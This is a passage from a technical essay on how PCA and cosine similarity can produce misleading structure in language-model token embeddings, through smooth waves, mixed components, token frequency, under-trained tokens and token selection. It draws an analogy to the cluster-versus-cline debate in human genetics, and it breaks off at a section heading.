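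Diaconis and colleagues then transformed the distances with an exponential curve, because small distances are more reliable than large ones. This makes all distant pairs look about equally dissimilar. For example, t1 is nearly as far from t6 as from t10, which a straight line cannot represent, so the scale bends. For legislators at positions x between 0 and 1, the first component is sin(3.67(x − ½)), the same wave as in the table above for σ = 2. The second is a cosine, apart from a constant, and plotting one against the other gives the horseshoe.

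The wave turns back slightly before the end, which explains why the most extreme legislators in the real data were slightly inside the tips of the curve. For the same reason, the second component is not a quadratic function of the first, although some accounts had claimed it was. In the limit of very long reach, however, the relation is exactly quadratic, because cos(πx) = 1 − 2 sin²(πx/2). The horseshoe that Wennberg and Henter found for the numbers from 1 to 100 therefore doesn't need an explanation specific to numbers.

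The voting data also contain two real groups, the parties, and the plot showed one horseshoe for each. In the corresponding model, PC1 separates the parties, and the next two components order the members within them. Each party's PC1 scores lie between 80 and 100 per cent of the maximum on its own side, with the members in the middle of the party furthest from zero, so no one falls between −0.8 and 0.8 of the maximum. On a single scale with a very long reach, 59 per cent of the tokens would fall in that range. Two well-separated groups therefore leave a gap between the ends, where crowding alone would still leave many tokens.

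### Waves from smooth data

PCA produces wave-shaped components from many kinds of smoothly varying data. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) relates the components of regular physical lattices to the waves that fit on them. Researchers often treat the components of image patches as waves too, but the relation holds rigorously only in an asymptotic limit (*Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing*, 2014). A small set of tokens may show only an approximate wave.

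The waves need not correspond to anything that oscillates. Suppose many brain cells produce the same bell-shaped response, z(t), but at slightly different times. If cell i has strength aᵢ and a small shift τᵢ, its response is approximately

aᵢ z(t) + aᵢ τᵢ z′(t)

The second term adds a new pattern, the slope of the bell, which rises above zero and then falls below it. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* uses this example to show that time shifts alone can create wave-like components. An analyst might mistake the second component for a separate process in the brain.

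*From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) discusses the problem for learned embeddings, citing Shinn (2023), who called such patterns "phantom oscillations" and found that they can come from noise, smoothness, or small shifts between observations. Each component typically has its own frequency, and the lowest frequencies explain the most variance. In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, a commentary on Shinn's work, Dyer and Kording (2023) caution that the most intuitive reading of a component may be wrong.

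The bend in Karkada and colleagues' embeddings comes from a real smoothness in the text, not from an error in the calculation. But a wave-shaped PC1 doesn't show that the model has a special mechanism for waves, or that it divides the scale into two crowded regions. A pattern that smoothness would not produce is more informative. For example, *From Neurons to Neutrons* reports that embeddings of the number of protons in an atomic nucleus separated even from odd numbers on the first two components. Smoothness would have put this pattern among the smallest components, because it alternates at every step and so has the highest possible frequency.

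### When a component is a mixture

PCA identifies individual directions only if their variances differ. The sine and cosine for the months have equal variance, so any rotation of the two axes describes the circle equally well. Nothing in the data favors a PC1 that separates winter from summer over one that separates spring from autumn. In practice, small irregularities determine which axes PCA returns. The two components that order the parties in the voting model also have equal variance in theory. In the real data, their eigenvalues were 0.0076 and 0.0063, compared with 0.132 for the component that separates the parties.

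The same can happen with two unrelated features. If a graded feature and some other feature have equal variance, are uncorrelated across the ten tokens and lie at right angles, PC1 can be any combination of the two, so its correlation with the label can be anything from 0 to 1. When the variances are nearly equal, removing a single token may rotate the axes.

Correlated features mix even when their directions are at right angles. Let the ten tokens have an even scale along v and a separate binary feature along another direction u, with t1 to t5 at −1 and t6 to t10 at +1. If the scale also has a variance of 1, the two features have a correlation of 0.87 across the tokens, as calculated earlier. Their covariance matrix is

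| | v | u |
|---|---|---|
| v | 1 | 0.87 |
| u | 0.87 | 1 |

Its eigenvectors are (v + u)/√2 and (v − u)/√2, so neither principal component matches the scale or the step alone. PC1 mixes the two equally and accounts for 94 per cent of the variance. PC2 is the difference between them, a sawtooth that rises from t1 to t5, drops, and rises again from t6 to t10.

The table compares PC1 for this mixture with PC1 for the other cases. It shows the upper half of the scale, with the highest score set to 1. The lower half is its mirror image.

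| Content of the embeddings | t6 | t7 | t8 | t9 | t10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even scale | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Nine binary features (very long reach) | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Co-occurrence with σ = 1 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Even scale plus one binary feature | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| One binary feature | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

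In the mixture, the gap between t5 and t6 is 6.7 times as wide as the gaps within each half. PC1 has the same correlation, 0.97, with the ten-point label and the two-group label. This tie is arguably the right result for vectors that contain both features equally.

Balanced data would avoid the mixing. Karkada and colleagues also analyse a model in which words have a season and several yes/no attributes, in every combination. Its components separate completely into waves for the season and one component for each attribute. Ten tokens with one token per label can't be balanced this way, because each position on the scale has only one value of the binary feature.

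### When singular vectors do match features

Under some conditions, training makes the mathematical axes match the model's features. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) studies this for attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine which earlier tokens affect the current one. A head uses a matrix to score each pair of tokens. Singular value decomposition splits this matrix into pairs of directions, with one direction for each of the two tokens, and ranks the pairs by their influence on the score.

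The researchers trained a small model with known features to compare those features with the singular vectors. In one case, the head had to respond when one feature was present in the first token and another in the second. After training, the top pair of singular vectors matched those two features. The researchers prove that the match is exact if the features are spread equally in all directions and only one pair matters to the head. If the spread is uneven, the match holds approximately as long as the features overlap little.

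With several pairs, the features must also be nearly at right angles to each other, because singular vectors are always exactly at right angles. Franco and colleagues prove that a penalty for interference between features can produce this. In a model with 100 features in 50 dimensions, they gave 20 pairs of features different strengths, and all 40 features came to match singular vectors, the strongest pairs first. The singular vectors seemed to move first, with the features then shifting towards them.

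The true features in GPT-2 and Pythia are unknown, so the researchers could test the match only indirectly. If it holds, a few singular directions should account for a head's attention to a given token, and they found evidence of this.

These results don't justify treating PC1 of ten token embeddings as a feature. A head's singular vectors come from weights trained to detect particular features, but the components of t1 to t10 depend on which tokens the analyst chose, and nothing in training pushed the features to be uncorrelated across that set. For the components to match features, the features would need to lie at right angles, vary independently across the chosen tokens, and have clearly different variances.

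### How signs turn a scale into groups

Some analyses keep only the sign of each component. *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) gives a reason to examine signs. It uses a table of whether each word ever follows each context in the training data, centered by subtracting the average over words. In a simplified model of next-token prediction, the word embeddings come to reflect the singular vectors of this centered table, and those with larger singular values emerge earlier in training.

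The researchers call each singular dimension a concept. A word has a positive value if it is associated with the concept and a negative value if it is opposed to it, and the magnitude gives the strength. They group words and contexts by their signs on several dimensions. Signs worked well for a small set of sentences about living things because the categories were discrete: the first dimension separated animals from plants, the second separated mammals from other animals, and another picked out cats.

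When tokens lie on a scale, the same method creates groups. Suppose there are nine kinds of context, where the first accepts every token above t1, the second every token above t2, and so on. The table then consists of the nine binary features described earlier, and its first dimension is the long-range wave. The signs of that dimension put t1 to t5 in one group and t6 to t10 in the other, although no kind of context is more important than the rest.

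Splitting tokens by the signs of more dimensions produces more groups but doesn't recover the scale. With 120 tokens arranged in the same way, the sign of the first dimension gives two groups of 60. The second changes sign after the 30th and 90th tokens, which makes four groups of 30. The third changes sign after the 20th, 60th and 100th tokens, which makes six groups of 20, 10, 30, 30, 10 and 20. The group boundaries are only the places where the waves cross zero, even though the groups look like a hierarchy of categories.

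The magnitudes would show this. Zhao and Thrampoulidis treat words with small values as neutral, and on the wave, the tokens next to a boundary have small values on the dimension that separates them. In the ten-token example, t5 and t6 score −0.16 and 0.16, so the sign puts them in opposite groups even though both are close to neutral.

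## How does token frequency enter components and cosines?

Training updates the embeddings of common tokens more often than those of rare ones, and output rows also have to reflect how probable each token is. Embeddings therefore differ by token frequency as well as by meaning. Frequency can also rise or fall with the label. For example, people write "two" far more often than "nineteen", and Wennberg and Henter suggested frequency as a possible reason for the crowding among ALBERT's larger numbers. In such cases, PC1 can correlate with the label even if the model doesn't store the property.

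### How frequency changes the rows

*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) explains that in a model with separate input and output matrices, only weight decay changes the input row of a token that never appears in training. Weight decay shrinks the row towards zero, and without it the row keeps its starting values. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) concludes that some token embeddings are probably still the random numbers from initialisation.

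Each training step changes every output row, but it moves only the correct token's row towards the final hidden state h. A token that never occurs is never correct, so every step pushes its row away from h. Over many steps, these pushes add up to nearly the same direction for all unseen tokens. Their output rows become similar although the model has learned nothing about what the tokens mean.

Frequency also has a direction of its own among the output rows. The log-probability of token i after a given text is eᵢ·h minus a normalising term that is the same for every token. Averaging over many texts gives

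average log-probability of token i = eᵢ·h̄ − constant

where h̄ is the average hidden state. A token's position along h̄ therefore gives its average log-probability, which should be close to its log frequency unless the token is likely in a few texts and very unlikely in the rest. *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings* (2024) derives a relation of this form and finds it in language models, along a direction that uses relatively few coordinates. The models picked up token frequencies very early in training.

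Suppose ten tokens, t1 to t10, are ordered so that each is half as frequent as the one before. The dot product of a token's output row with h̄ then falls by about log 2, or 0.69, at each step, so the output rows contain an even scale with ten positions, whatever the tokens mean. If the model uses the same matrix for input and output, the input rows contain this scale too.

Adam's rescaling of the updates also depends on token frequency. Adam divides by the square root of a token's average squared gradient, and Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that this average is roughly proportional to the token's frequency (with a mean R² of 0.85). If one token is a hundred times rarer than another, Adam therefore multiplies its gradients by a factor about ten times as large.

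Frequent tokens have longer vectors in some models and shorter ones in others. Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2016) say in *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks* that frequent words have longer vectors because training updates them more often. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found the opposite in language models with 1.3 and 2.6 billion parameters, where length and frequency correlated at −0.41 to −0.52. When they changed Adam to rescale all tokens equally, the correlations rose to between 0.69 and 0.74.

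Differences in length alone can produce the false blocks described earlier. Ten vectors that point in the same direction, with lengths from 1 to 10, have raw cosines of 1, but after centring they are evenly spaced along PC1. If rarer tokens have longer vectors, both the spread along PC1 and the false blocks come from frequency.

### Seen and barely seen tokens

Some tokens in a vocabulary hardly ever occur in the training data, partly because developers often build the tokenizer from a different, smaller body of text. The tokenizer also keeps the fragments it merged into longer tokens, even if the fragments never appear on their own.

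Land and Bartolo looked for under-trained tokens in a range of open models. They ranked tokens by the length of the input row in models with separate input and output matrices, and by cosine distance from the average row of known unused tokens in models with a shared matrix. They then prompted each model to repeat the most suspicious 2 per cent of tokens, and counted a token as under-trained if the model gave it a probability below 1 per cent on every prompt. They confirmed 556 such tokens in Llama 3 8B and 3,161 in Gemma 2B. Under-trained tokens typically made up 0.1 to 1 per cent of the vocabulary.

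The number of under-trained tokens depends on the training data as well as the tokenizer. GPT-NeoX 20B and OLMo v1.7 7B use the same tokenizer, but Land and Bartolo confirmed 10 under-trained tokens in GPT-NeoX and 178 in OLMo. Because OLMo's training data are public, they could also compare their measures with each token's count in the data. The measures followed the counts across ten orders of magnitude, not just among the rarest tokens.

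In most models, the distribution of these measures had two peaks, one for ordinary tokens and a smaller one near zero for under-trained tokens. An analyst whose token set includes both kinds can find two groups unrelated to the label.

Suppose the model has seen t2, t3, t6, t7 and t10 often, but has never seen the other five, and weight decay has shrunk those five input rows to zero. Let each seen token have a shared part of length 1 and a remainder of length 1, all at right angles. There is no feature that follows the label. After centring, the cosines are:

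| Pair | Centred cosine |
|---|---|
| Two unseen tokens | 1.00 |
| Two seen tokens | 0.09 |
| One seen and one unseen token | −0.52 |

Every seen token scores 0.55 on PC1 and every unseen token scores −0.55, and PC1 accounts for 43 per cent of the variance. Its correlation with the label is only 0.03, because the seen tokens are scattered along the order. But if the five unseen tokens were t6 to t10, the same vectors would give an absolute correlation of 0.87 and a clean break in the middle, exactly as a binary feature would.

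In this example, the split reaches PC1 only if the shared part is at least 0.45 times as long as the remainder, which means a raw cosine of about 0.17 between seen tokens. That cosine is far above the averages in *LLaCO* for random pairs of tokens, but ten tokens of one kind may reach it. *LLaCO* excluded special tokens, rows without a tokenizer entry and rows of almost zero length before measuring those averages. Ordinary words can also have rare variants, such as an ordinal with a capital letter and no space before it, so the same precaution makes sense for a set of ten.

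### A binary property that frequency makes look graded

Frequency can also turn two groups into an apparent scale. Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens*, a paper from the NeurIPS conference, studied a small model that classifies texts as positive or negative. It has one attention layer, which computes a weighted average of the token embeddings, and a fixed output vector v, which turns that average into a score. The researchers proved that after one step of gradient descent, each token's embedding is

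new embedding = old embedding + (η/2)·α·v + error

where η is the step size. The number α is the token's signed frequency, which is its number of occurrences in positive texts, minus its number in negative texts, divided by the total number of tokens in the data.

A token's position along v combines how common it is with how strongly it indicates one class. A word that makes up 0.01 per cent of the text and has 95 per cent of its occurrences in positive reviews has an α of 0.00009. A word ten times as common with 55 per cent in positive reviews has an α of 0.0001. The two words move by almost the same amount, although the first is a much clearer sign of a positive review.

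Now suppose t1 to t5 occur only in negative texts and t6 to t10 only in positive ones, so the property is binary. If the tokens occur 500, 400, 300, 200, 100, 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 times, their shifts along v are proportional to

−5, −4, −3, −2, −1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5

These have a correlation of 0.997 with the label. The positions look like an even scale apart from a slightly wider gap in the middle, and all the variation within each group comes from frequency.

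The proof covers only the first training step, and its bound on the error shrinks slowly as the embeddings get longer. With 4,096 dimensions, the bound is about 1.4η, which is larger than the frequency term's maximum of 0.5η. The error may be much smaller in practice, but the proof guarantees the pattern only for extremely long embeddings.

Wu and colleagues also trained their models, including a two-layer version, to convergence on film reviews from IMDB and business reviews from Yelp. Tokens more typical of positive reviews again had higher positions along v. For these plots, however, they divided each token's signed count by its total occurrences, which removes overall frequency from the comparison. In their simulated data, all tokens were about equally common. The experiments therefore support the link between position and class, but don't show how much of frequency's effect remains at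 the end of training. The model is also a classifier, and the researchers note that their analysis covers only how often tokens occur, not how they depend on one another.

### Frequency in older word embeddings

The clearest evidence that frequency alone can create similarity comes from methods that predate current language models. In *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) trained skip-gram (a version of Word2vec), GloVe and FastText embeddings on English Wikipedia. They sorted the words into bins by log frequency, then averaged the cosines of 500 random word pairs for every combination of two bins.

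In all three methods, pairs of frequent words had the highest average cosine. GloVe also gave moderate to high cosines to words of similar frequency and low cosines to words of very different frequency. These patterns might have arisen because frequent words really are more alike in meaning.

To rule that out, the researchers shuffled all the words in Wikipedia and trained the embeddings again. Each word kept its frequency but lost its normal neighbours, so no pair of words should have been more similar than any other. Average cosines still depended heavily on frequency, and frequent words were again similar to one another. A measure based on straight-line distance also varied with frequency, so cosine similarity was not the cause. The effect persisted in all 78 combinations of training settings they tried.

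The first two principal components of the skip-gram vectors were also closely associated with frequency, and the association was stronger after shuffling. An analyst who ran PCA on ten words from the shuffled text could therefore find an orderly PC1 even though the embeddings contain no information about meaning. If the words' frequencies correlated with the label, PC1 would too.

Valentini and colleagues then tested how much this matters for a common use of word embeddings, which is to measure gender bias in text. They defined the bias of a word as

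bias = cos(word, *she*) − cos(word, *he*)

so that positive values mean a female association. They removed random sentences containing "he" until the word occurred about a million, 100,000 or 10,000 times, down from about 12 million. The frequency of "she" hardly changed. Random removal should leave the typical neighbours of "he" the same, so a good measure of bias should hardly change either.

How male or female words appeared depended heavily on how common each pronoun was, and the effect differed by method. With FastText, every word appeared female once "he" was rare enough. With skip-gram, mainly frequent words shifted. GloVe was the most sensitive, because frequent words moved towards the more common pronoun and rare words moved towards the less common one. "War" and "battle" could appear more female than "hostess", and "lioness" more male than "wrestler". Measures based on "African"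 and "European", or "rich" and "poor", had the same problem.

Token frequency also affects directions drawn between two tokens. If t1 is much more common than t10, the direction from t1 to t10 partly measures frequency. Tokens between them may then fall in order along it simply because their frequencies are in that order.

### Why BERT gave the opposite result

*Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) found that cosines between frequent words can also be too low. The study used hidden states from BERT, an older Google model that learns by filling in missing words, so the same word had a different vector in each sentence.

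One test used 5,423 pairs of sentences that share a word, which experts had marked as having the same meaning in both sentences or different meanings. "Carry", for example, means different things in carrying camping gear and in sound carrying over water. Cosines fell as word frequency rose, both among pairs with the same meaning and among pairs with different meanings. The researchers also used cosines to predict the experts' answers, with a cut-off fitted to the data. For the most frequent tenth of the examples, the experts judged 54 per cent of pairs to have the same meaning, but only 25 per cent were predicted to.

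A second test included pairs of different words that people had rated for similarity from 1 to 10. Cosines were again lower for frequent words, even after the researchers accounted for the ratings. Correcting for this by adding frequency to the regression hardly helped. Cosines alone explained 44.3 per cent of the variance in the ratings, and cosines and frequency together explained 44.6 per cent.

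The likely reason is that frequent words have more varied hidden states. Zhou and colleagues took ten sentences for each of 39,621 words and found the smallest sphere enclosing each word's ten vectors. The sphere's radius correlated with log frequency (r = 0.62). Frequent words also tend to have more meanings, but frequency predicted the radius even after they accounted for that.

The two studies are compatible because they compare different things. Valentini and colleagues compared random pairs of words, with one vector per word, while Zhou and colleagues compared vectors from particular sentences and judged them against human ratings. An embedding matrix gives each token only one vector, as the older methods do for each word. But neither study examined a model that predicts the next token, so neither gives a correction to apply to t1 to t10.

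### Tests on newer models

More recent work confirms, using different measurements, that frequency affects token embeddings. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) tracked how far each token's embedding moved around its average position across saved versions of a model, leaving out the early part of training. Rarer tokens tended to move more, and the typical distance had a correlation of about −0.5 with log frequency in the Pythia and SmolLM2 language models, which had 160 million to 1.7 billion parameters.

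The pattern was much weaker in EuroBERT, a multilingual model that fills in missing words, with a correlation of about −0.2 in the smaller version and 0.1 in the larger one. Bernas and colleagues suggest that the different training task and a more even balance of languages may explain the difference. Adam's larger steps for rare tokens could also contribute to the pattern in Pythia and SmolLM2, but the study did not test this.

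The result means that an analyst with one saved version of a model can be less certain of the positions of rare tokens. If t8, t9 and t10 are rare, their scores may be out of order or unevenly spaced because of when training stopped. Some developers publish earlier versions of their models, and averaging a token's position over several of them would reduce this noise but would not remove a consistent effect of frequency.

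These tests and those of Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk cover models of up to 2.6 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The tests measure movement and length, not whether frequent tokens have high cosines with one another, so they don't show whether Valentini and colleagues' main finding holds for current models.

### Removing frequency from the vectors

A common correction, proposed by Mu and Viswanath in *All-but-the-Top* (2017), is to delete the largest principal components. The analyst subtracts the vocabulary's average vector, runs PCA, and removes each word's scores on the top few components. *Unsupervised Post-processing of Word Vectors via Conceptor Negation* (2018) explains that this should help because the dot product of two words is a sum with one term for each component. If the top components contain frequency, deleting them removes frequency from the similarity.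 The paper also proposes an alternative to deleting whole components.

*Zipfian Whitening* (Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues, 2024) argues against using an ordinary average, which gives every word in the vocabulary the same weight even though "the" occurs about a million times as often as "isotropy". Most words are rare, so the ordinary average mainly reflects rare words. The paper instead weights each word by its frequency, both in the average and in whitening, which rescales the principal components so that they all have equal variance.

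They tested these corrections by building sentence vectors from word vectors and comparing the sentence vectors' similarities with human ratings. The table shows the scores, and higher is better.

| Correction | GloVe | Word2vec |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2 | 57.0 |
| Ordinary centring | 45.2 | 55.9 |
| Frequency-weighted centring | 52.3 | 58.8 |
| Removing top components | 54.3 | 57.0 |
| Ordinary whitening | 52.2 | 56.0 |
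| Frequency-weighted whitening | 66.9 | 66.5 |

Frequency-weighted whitening works best for sentence similarity. But that test doesn't measure the spacing between individual tokens, so a correction can do well on it and still distort the spacing of ten tokens.

The analyst has to calculate the whitening from the whole vocabulary and then apply it to the ten tokens, because whitening calculated from the ten tokens alone is useless. Ten centred vectors have at most nine components, and giving all nine the same variance makes every pair of tokens equally far apart. A line, a curve and two noisy groups all get cosines of −1/9. With frequency weights, the dot product of any two different tokens becomes −1, and a token with share f of the total frequency has a squared length of 1/f − 1. The result then depends only on frequency, which the correction should have removed.

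Frequency-weighted centring doesn't prevent false blocks either. If t1 to t10 are evenly spaced and each is half as frequent as the one before, their weighted average is at 1.99, almost exactly on t2. The break in the cosine table then moves from the middle of the scale to t2, with t1 on one side and t3 to t10 on the other.

Removing components can also delete most of a real feature that the model stores. Suppose the ten tokens have a graded feature and a frequency feature with equal variance, in perpendicular directions, and the two features have a correlation of 0.80 across the tokens. PC1 is then an equal mixture of both and accounts for 90 per cent of the variance. If the analyst removes PC1, the remaining component has a correlation of only 0.32 with the label.

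A more selective method is to estimate a frequency direction from the whole vocabulary and remove only that direction. If it is at right angles to the feature direction, the feature's scale is unchanged. If the cosine between them is 0.8, the scale shrinks to 0.6 times its length but keeps its relative spacing. The scale disappears only if the two directions are the same.

### Word length

The length of a word or token can have a similar effect. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) looked for regular geometric relations in Gemma 2 2B. If the model had a single direction from a country to its capital, Austria, Vienna, Switzerland and Bern should form a parallelogram, or at least a shape with two parallel sides. In the model's earliest layer, such shapes were usually badly distorted.

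The researchers ran PCA on the differences between paired words and found that the first component mainly measured the difference in length between the words' last tokens. "Switzerland" was out of place because it is much longer than the other three names. They call such directions distractor features, and couldn't always tell what the others represented.

To remove them, Li and colleagues used linear discriminant analysis, which finds directions along which known groups differ a lot relative to the variation within each group. The groups became tighter and the shapes more regular. With only ten tokens, this method is as prone to overfitting as a linear probe.

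Length, unlike frequency, is easy to check by counting characters. For the words "one" to "ten", the correlation between length and value is only 0.19, so length could not explain a PC1 that closely follows value. The numerals 5 to 14 are a much worse choice because the first five have one digit and the last five have two, which makes length a binary feature with a correlation of 0.87 with value.

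### Adjusting the correlation for frequency

Analysts can also leave the vectors unchanged and adjust the correlation. Suppose PC1 and the label of t1 to t10 have a correlation of 0.80, the label and log frequency also have a correlation of 0.80, and PC1 and log frequency have a correlation of 0.95. The partial correlation measures how closely PC1 and the label are related after subtracting what a straight-line fit on log frequency predicts for each:

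r(PC1, label given frequency) = (r_PL − r_PF × r_LF) / √((1 − r_PF²)(1 − r_LF²))

Here P stands for PC1, L for the label and F for log frequency. The calculation is

(0.80 − 0.95 × 0.80) / √((1 − 0.9025)(1 − 0.64)) = 0.04 / 0.187 = 0.21

PC1 has a correlation of 0.95 with frequency, and frequency has a correlation of 0.80 with the label. If PC1 were related to the label only through frequency, we would expect their correlation to be 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76. The actual correlation is 0.80, only 0.04 higher. After controlling for the label, PC1 and frequency still have a correlation of 0.86, so PC1 seems to reflect mostly frequency.

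Ten tokens are too few to be confident about the adjusted value of 0.21. Its usual 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.52 to 0.77. The adjusted value is also sensitive to small changes in the original correlation, because its numerator and denominator are both small. If the original correlation had been 0.85 instead of 0.80, the adjusted value would have been 0.48.

The adjustment can also be wrong in other ways, even with perfectly measured correlations:

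| Situation | PC1 and label | Label and frequency | PC1 and frequency | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.21 |
| Only frequency matters, but the counts are inaccurate | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| Only the label matters | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Another property affects both PC1 and frequency | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 | −1.00 |

Inaccurate counts are common, because most developers don't publish their training data and analysts have to estimate frequencies from other text. In the second row, the estimated log frequencies have a correlation of 0.90 with the true ones. Adjusting for the true values would reduce the correlation to zero, but adjusting for the estimates leaves a false correlation of 0.40.

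In the third row, PC1 measures the property with some noise, and frequency has no effect on PC1. Adjusting for frequency still lowers the correlation from 0.80 to 0.62, because frequency contains information about the label. A lower correlation after adjustment therefore does not prove that frequency caused the difference.

The last row is an extreme case. Suppose PC1 measures only how informal a word is, which is unrelated to the label, and words are more frequent if they are informal or have a high label. Among words of equal frequency, those with higher labels must be less informal. Adjusting for frequency therefore creates a perfect negative correlation between PC1 and the label, which were previously uncorrelated.

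The formula also assumes that frequency has a linear effect. If t6 to t10 barely appeared in the training data, their embeddings may differ abruptly from the rest, and subtracting a linear fit leaves much of that difference. If log frequency falls by the same amount from each token to the next, its correlation with the label is exactly −1. The formula then divides zero by zero, and no adjustment can separate the label from frequency in those ten tokens.

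## How do the choice and number of tokens create structure?

The choice of tokens can create structure that isn't in the model. Leaving out tokens from the middle of a scale produces two groups, and adding tokens from one part of the scale moves the centre and can turn PC1 towards a different feature. In a set of only ten tokens, at least one component always correlates noticeably with the label.

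### Leaving out the middle

Analysts often choose extreme tokens because their labels are the least ambiguous. Suppose the model stores an even scale, but the analyst takes only t1 to t3 and t8 to t10. Their positions are −4.5, −3.5, −2.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. Neighbours within each half are one unit apart, while t3 and t8 are five units apart. The usual measures now favour two groups much more strongly:

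| Measure | All ten tokens | Six extreme tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance between two groups | 76% | 95% |
| Silhouette score for two groups | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Highest correlation of a two-valued score with the label | 0.87 | 0.97 |

The last row matters most because a correlation of 0.95 across all ten tokens would rule out a score with exactly two values, but the same correlation across these six would not.

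The labels have the same gap as the scores, so plotting the scores against the original labels still gives a straight line. Renumbering the tokens from 1 to 6 replaces the line with a jump. Only the slope within each half can distinguish a graded feature from a binary one, because a binary feature would make each half flat. But differences within the halves make up just 5 per cent of the variance, so even short remainders can hide the slope.

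The tokenizer can also leave a gap, because some words are not single tokens. If the missing words are mostly from the middle of a scale, the remaining words will look like two groups even though the analyst did not choose extremes.

### Adding more of one range

Suppose an analyst has all ten tokens and adds the capitalised forms of t1 to t5, because the tokenizer has none for the others. Each capitalised token has the same position on the scale as its lower-case form but lies seven units away from it in a perpendicular direction that represents capitalisation.

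Adding the five capitalised tokens leaves the original embeddings unchanged but lowers the average label from 5.5 to 4.67. The sign change that splits a centred cosine table therefore moves from between t5 and t6 to between t4 and t5. PC1 changes even more. Its correlation with the label drops from 1 with the ten lower-case tokens to 0.73 with all 15, and its correlation with capitalisation is now 0.93. The capitalised and lower-case tokens form two groups 3.6 units apart on PC1, with steps of 0.55 within each group.

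Adding the capitalised forms of all ten tokens would have avoided the mixing. Capitalisation would then be unrelated to the label, so PC1 would match capitalisation exactly and PC2 would show the scale undistorted. An analyst who looked only at PC1 would miss the scale.

### Clusters or gradients in human genetics

Geneticists have debated for more than twenty years whether the clusters they find in human DNA result from their choice of which people to sample. In their data, a person corresponds to a token, a genetic marker to a coordinate, and the person's place of origin to a label.

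In 2002, a team led by Noah Rosenberg analysed 377 genetic markers from 1,056 people in 52 populations. They used Structure, a program that divides each person's ancestry among inferred populations without using information about where the person comes from. Most people fell into groups that matched major geographic regions. But researchers choose the number of groups, and as with k-means, that number needn't reflect anything in the data. *Population Genomics and the Statistical Values of Race* cites a warning from Structure's designers that there may be no natural answer to how many populations there are when populations vary continuously.

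Serre and Pääbo (2004), in *Evidence for Gradients of Human Genetic Diversity Within and Among Continents*, argued that the clusters might come from gaps in sampling. They compared two sets of people using the same 20 markers. The first contained 89 people from 15 populations in sub-Saharan Africa, western Europe and Southeast Asia. The second contained 90 people from 52 populations, spread across the world roughly as humans are. With two inferred populations, Structure assigned 83 per cent of the first set almost entirely to one or the other, separating Africans from non-Africans. In the second set, it assigned everyone a fairly even mixture of the two.

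They also took samples of 261 people from the data used in 2002, with about five from each population. Structure now modelled most people as mixtures, and the proportions changed gradually across Eurasia and the Americas. A break remained between East Asians and Native Americans, but it coincided with a gap in the sample, because the data contained no native people from North America.

However, Serre and Pääbo had also changed a setting in the program. The 2002 analysis assumed that the frequencies of genetic variants are correlated between populations because of shared ancestry, while theirs assumed independent frequencies. When they analysed one of their own even samples with the original assumption, the continental clusters returned, so the difference in that comparison came from the assumption rather than the sampling.

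Rosenberg, Mahajan and colleagues replied in *Clines, Clusters, and the Effect of Study Design* (2005) by varying one choice at a time. They expanded the data to 993 markers from 1,048 people and ran the program Structure 367,220 times, with different numbers of markers, people and clusters, different geographic spreads, and both assumptions about variant frequencies. For each run, they measured how strongly Structure assigned people to single clusters.

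With the other choices held constant, sample size explained an average of 51 per cent of the variation in this measure, and the number of markers explained 45 per cent. Geographic spread explained only 4.5 per cent, and more even samples usually gave slightly stronger clusters, the opposite of what Serre and Pääbo had predicted. Rosenberg and colleagues also argued that 20 markers and about 90 people are generally too few to reveal clusters. A smooth result from so little data is therefore weak evidence of a gradient. Likewise, a noisy cosine table with no visible blocks is weak evidence that a feature is graded.

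Every sample in their test came from the same collection of people, so choosing samples more evenly couldn't fill a region where nobody had been sampled, such as native North America. Other data suggest that filling such gaps matters. *Typological thinking in human genomics research contributes to the production and prominence of scientific racism* describes a PCA plot of people from New York City in which the continental clusters of standard datasets blur into a continuum. But many New Yorkers have recent ancestors from several continents, so the plot partly reflects modern migration, not only the inclusion of people missing from earlier samples.

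Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that human genetic diversity has both gradients and clusters. They fitted the genetic distance between pairs of populations with the equation

genetic distance = 0.0032 + 0.0049 × D + 0.0153 × B

where D is the distance between them in thousands of kilometres, and B is 1 if an ocean, the Himalayas or the Sahara lies between them and 0 otherwise. Crossing a barrier thus adds as much genetic distance as travelling about 3,100 kilometres without crossing one. Distance alone explained 69.0 per cent of the variation, and adding the barriers raised this to 72.9 per cent. The steps are small, but with enough markers, a clustering program can find them.

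The same equation could describe token embeddings, with D as the difference in labels and B as a suspected boundary. Cacioli's test for a jump at 10 or 100 uses the same logic. Fitting the equation is more informative than clustering because it estimates the step size and the slope together.

Filling gaps works for only some kinds of token. If there is a gap between "three" and "eight", an analyst can add the number words between them. But there are only ten digits and twelve months, so a gap between two neighbouring months can't be due to missing months.

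### Uneven groups in PCA

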